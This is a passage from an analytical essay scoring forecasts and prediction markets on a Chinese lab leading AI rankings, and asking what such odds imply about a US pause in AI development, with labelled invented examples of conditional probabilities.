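| First place | Any Chinese organisation, 13 November 2026 | 10%, January 2026 | No | 0.010 |

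The outcomes of the two benchmark questions and the three questions from 2026 follow from the rules and the public results. No Chinese model had led Arena's overall table by the end of November 2026.

The average score is 0.076, much better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Questions on compute thresholds average 0.029, those on first place 0.035 and those on benchmarks 0.046. More than half of the total error comes from one question, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about a place in the top three.

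A constant forecast of 50% was easy to beat, though. A rule that gave 90% to the questions about compute thresholds and 10% to everything else would have scored 0.077, almost the same as the forecasters. This rule was chosen with hindsight, but it requires no knowledge of any particular lab. The forecasters clearly knew that a low threshold was easier to reach than first place, but the table contains little evidence that they knew much more.

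The scores also depend on the date of the forecast. The year-long contract for 2025 scores 0.16 using the 40% it reached after R1, and 0.0004 using its 2% in late December. The FrontierMath market scores 0.21 using its 46% in January, and 0.02 using its 15% in December. On the top-three question, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's November 2024 forecast of 24% would score 0.58.

Metaculus publishes a baseline score that avoids this problem by averaging over a question's whole life. At any one moment, the score is

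baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ q)

where *q* is the probability that forecasters gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores zero, and certainty in the right answer scores 100.

Metaculus' *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained by a* (2024), the question on whether a Chinese developer had used American cloud computing, shows how much the average forecast can differ from the last one. The final forecast was 15% and the answer was No, for a Brier score of 0.023. The baseline score was 40.4, which corresponds to a *q* of about 66%, so over the year forecasters had typically put the chance of Yes at about 34%. A forecast of 34% has a Brier score of about 0.11, five times worse. Final forecasts can therefore overstate how accurate a crowd was for most of the time a question was open.

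### Why twelve results can't establish calibration

The probabilities in the twelve forecasts add up to 4.1, and four of the events happened. That match is weak evidence of good calibration, because even if every forecast had been exactly right and the questions independent, any number of events from two to six would have been unsurprising.

The first-place questions are even less informative. If all five forecast probabilities were right, there was a 47% chance that all five questions would resolve No. The outcomes are consistent with those forecasts, but also with a Chinese lab never having had any chance of leading.

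The questions were also not independent. R1 settled the top-three question, was the obvious candidate to match o3 in January 2025, and was probably the model most forecasters had in mind when comparing Chinese models with OpenAI's in March. A somewhat better or worse training run at DeepSeek could have changed three rows of the table.

Some results follow from others. Struct's *Will a Chinese model become #1 before April?* preserves a Polymarket contract with the same rules as the year-long one but a deadline of 31 March 2025. It drew $78,000 from 271 traders and ended with Yes at 0.1 cents. Since no Chinese model led at any point in 2025, none led in the first quarter, so this contract's result adds no information to the year-long one's.

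The monthly contests would add many more repeats. If each of 12 contests had contracts on five Chinese companies, all priced at 1 cent and all resolving No, adding those 60 results would cut the average score from 0.076 to 0.013. The forecasters would look six times better, mostly because American companies had stayed ahead all year.

Any-time questions cause a different problem, because they can resolve early only as Yes. If 100 three-year questions each have a true chance of 50%, and the events are spread evenly over the period, about 17 questions will have resolved after one year, all of them Yes, and a forecast of 50% will look far too low. After three years, about 50 will have resolved Yes and 50 No, and the forecast will have been right. All four Yes results in the table came before their deadlines. The 2026 contracts still open on Polymarket and Kalshi were both at 12% in early June.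 If both resolve No, each will add a score of 0.014.

Metaculus seems to allow for this in its baseline scores. A steady forecast of 83% would earn 73 points, but the score on dschwarz and will_aldred's question about a Chinese frontier lab was only 25.5. The question was open for 364 of its planned 946 days. If the remaining days count as zero, a score of 25.5 implies an average forecast of about 79%, which is close to the final figure. Without this adjustment, forecasters could improve their expected score by exaggerating the chance of Yes early on, because a quick Yes would leave no time for the exaggeration to lower their score.

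The surviving questions may also be a biased selection. Metaculus lists a No for whether a Chinese model would outscore all of xAI's by the end of March 2025, but no percentage survives to score. Manifold's *What organization will top the LLM* links to another market, on whether China would have the best language model by the end of 2025, which stood at 19% that August. If that market used Arena to decide which model was best, it resolved No and scores 0.036, but it could have used a different measure. People also tend to write questions about a lab after it has made news, and sites that copy markets probably favour those with more activity. It is hard to tell whether this selection makes the record look better or worse than it should.

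### Did forecasters underrate China, the United States or both?

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in general, according to Todd (2026), a writer on AI who compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

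| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
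| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for the errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. Todd also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so low scores climb slowly and then seem to jump.

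Other scorings are less one-sided. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, and about 13 too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks. They expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd later expected by the end of 2026, so how accurate forecasts look depends partly on the choice of forecasters.

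Some forecasters predicted faster progress than occurred. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves extremely quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

Metaculus's older record on AI is mixed. In 2023, Metaculus rejected a claim that its forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions, which had a Brier score of 0.207, were "near chance." That score is slightly better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a 2023 analysis published by Open Philanthropy, covers 69 resolved questions, many of them about quantities. On the quantity questions, the average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. Higher is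 better, and a positive score means the forecast did better than treating every value in the range as equally likely. About 70% of the forecasts had positive scores.

The same analysis found that forecasters' optimism differed significantly between benchmark questions and compute questions. It cites an earlier review of 64 questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Todd's results suggest that forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, but those results mostly cover a later period, when progress was faster.

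Almost all of this evidence concerns the most capable models, which were American. A contract on a Chinese lead depends on the difference between the two countries, and forecasters can underestimate both countries' progress and still get the difference right. If Chinese models stay seven months behind while the frontier rises by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the gap is about 8 points. If both countries then double their pace and the lag stays at seven months, Chinese models will reach any fixed score in half the time, but the gap will grow to about 16 points.

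The FrontierMath market fits this description. No Chinese model had a verified score above 25.2% by the end of 2025, but by July 2026 Kimi K3 scored about 39% on the benchmark's hardest tier. Chinese developers had therefore passed the 25.2% threshold within seven months of the deadline, and perhaps much sooner. Over the same period, American models improved from about 40% to over 90% on the main benchmark.

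Arena shows the same pattern. In the week ending 6 September 2026, IT之家 recorded four new Chinese models entering the top 15 of the web development table. In the overall table, the best Chinese model ranked 12th.

In late 2024, forecasters seem to have underrated Chinese labs in particular. RAND's forecasters put the chance of a top-three place at only 24% to 30%. That autumn, the State of AI Report predicted that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests within a year, and it later judged that R1 had fulfilled the prediction. The prediction didn't mention China or give a probability, so it can't go in the table, but it shows that an informed observer could expect a rapid catch-up at the time.

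After R1, traders may have made the opposite mistake and overestimated China's chances. They put the chance of a Chinese lead in 2025 at 40%, but by May American companies had pushed R1 down to eighth place. Forecasters had probably underestimated how quickly those companies would release something better. The later forecasts of 5.7% and 10% were much more cautious.

The bigger surprises were about which American company would lead. In December 2025, Good Judgment Open's forecasters gave Google a 52% chance of leading in May 2026 and Anthropic 13%, but Anthropic had the highest-scoring model by March.

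### A Chinese lead if American labs paused

The odds of a Chinese lead don't show whether the United States has room to pause, though people sometimes cite them to argue that it does. If traders give China a 10% chance, that figure averages over every future they consider possible, including the many in which nobody pauses, so it doesn't measure China's chances if American labs did.

Let *L* be a Chinese lead by some date. The overall probability is a weighted average:

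P(L) = P(pause) × P(L if pause) + P(no pause) × P(L if no pause)

The four traders below are invented. Each would accept a price of 10 cents.

| Trader (invented) | Chance of a US pause | Chinese lead if pause | Chinese lead if no pause | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 91% | 1% | 10% |
| D | 2% | 50% | 9.2% | 10% |

Trader A thinks a pause would make no difference, and trader C thinks it would make a Chinese lead very likely. The same price is consistent with both views. The price puts an upper limit on the chance of a Chinese lead after a pause only if a pause is more likely than a Chinese lead. For example, if the chance of a pause is 20%, a price of 10 cents implies that the chance of a Chinese lead after a pause is at most 50%.

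When a pause is unlikely, beliefs about its effects barely move the price. In September 2025, a Metaculus question listed beside dschwarz and will_aldred's asked whether three or more frontier labs would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026. It had 81 forecasters and stood at 4%. Suppose a pause, which is a different event, also had a 4% chance. If traders then raised their estimate of a Chinese lead after a pause from 10% to 60%, the overall probability would rise by two percentage points, the same as the bid-ask spread on Polymarket's contract in May 2026.

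The effect of a pause also depends on its kind. Arena ranks public models, so if American labs stopped training new models, their existing ones would presumably stay in the table and a Chinese model would still have to beat the leader. At their present pace, Chinese labs would need about seven months to catch up, going by Epoch AI's average lag. They might need longer on Arena, where the best Chinese score rose by only 24 points between March and November 2026 and the remaining gap was 39 points. A halt to releases alone would make a Chinese first place on Arena more likely without slowing American research.

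If American labs paused, Chinese labs might slow down too, because some may be training on American models' answers and would have nothing newer to copy. But a long pause could also free engineers and investment for Chinese companies. Either effect would be too slow to influence the contracts that expire at the end of 2026.

### What a conditional question can and can't answer

A direct question would be "If the leading American labs pause, will a Chinese lab take the lead?" None of the 12 questions in the table has this condition, and neither do the Polymarket and Kalshi contracts for 2026.

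The Metaculus question on cloud computing counted only because a Chinese firm had met its condition, and a question conditional on a US pause would likewise count only if the pause happened. To estimate what difference a condition makes, forecasters need a second question for the case in which it isn't met. For a pause, the two questions would cover a Chinese lead with a US pause and without one. Only one of them would count, depending on whether the United States paused during the period.

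Even a perfectly accurate pair might not reveal the effect of pausing. American labs would be more likely to pause in some situations than in others, and those situations also affect China's chances. In this invented example, they pause mainly when they feel safely ahead:

| Invented figures | Comfortable US lead | Close race |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in this situation | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a US pause | 20% | 2% |
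| Chinese lead without a pause | 2% | 15% |
| Chinese lead with a pause | 6% | 45% |

A pause triples China's chances in both situations. But 10 out of every 11 pauses happen when the United States is comfortably ahead, so the chance of a Chinese lead given a pause is

(0.10 × 6% + 0.01 × 45%) / 0.11 ≈ 9.5%

The same calculation without a pause gives 9.2%. The small difference between the two forecasts understates the effect of pausing. If Congress imposed a pause regardless of the situation, the chance of a Chinese lead would be 25.5%, compared with 8.5% if it banned pauses.

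The bias could also go the other way. If labs paused mainly because a Chinese competitor had stolen their best model, a Chinese lead would often follow a pause that hadn't caused it. If they paused under an agreement that also bound Chinese labs, we couldn't use a low conditional forecast to predict what would happen if the United States stopped alone.

More detailed conditions would remove some of the difference between the cases with and without a pause. A question could specify that only American labs pause, for at least a year, under a law, when the best Chinese model is four to eight months behind on Epoch AI's index. But each added detail also makes the condition less likely to be met. If the condition had only a 1% chance of being met, forecasters would have a 99% chance of receiving nothing for their work.

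Two ordinary contracts could provide the same estimate without annulling any trades. One would pay if American labs paused, and the other if they paused and a Chinese lab then took the lead. If the first cost 4 cents and the second 1 cent, the implied chance of a Chinese lead after a pause would be 25%. But small pricing errors would change this estimate a lot. If the fair price were between 3 and 5 cents for the first contract and between 0.5 and 1.5 cents for the second, the implied chance could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.
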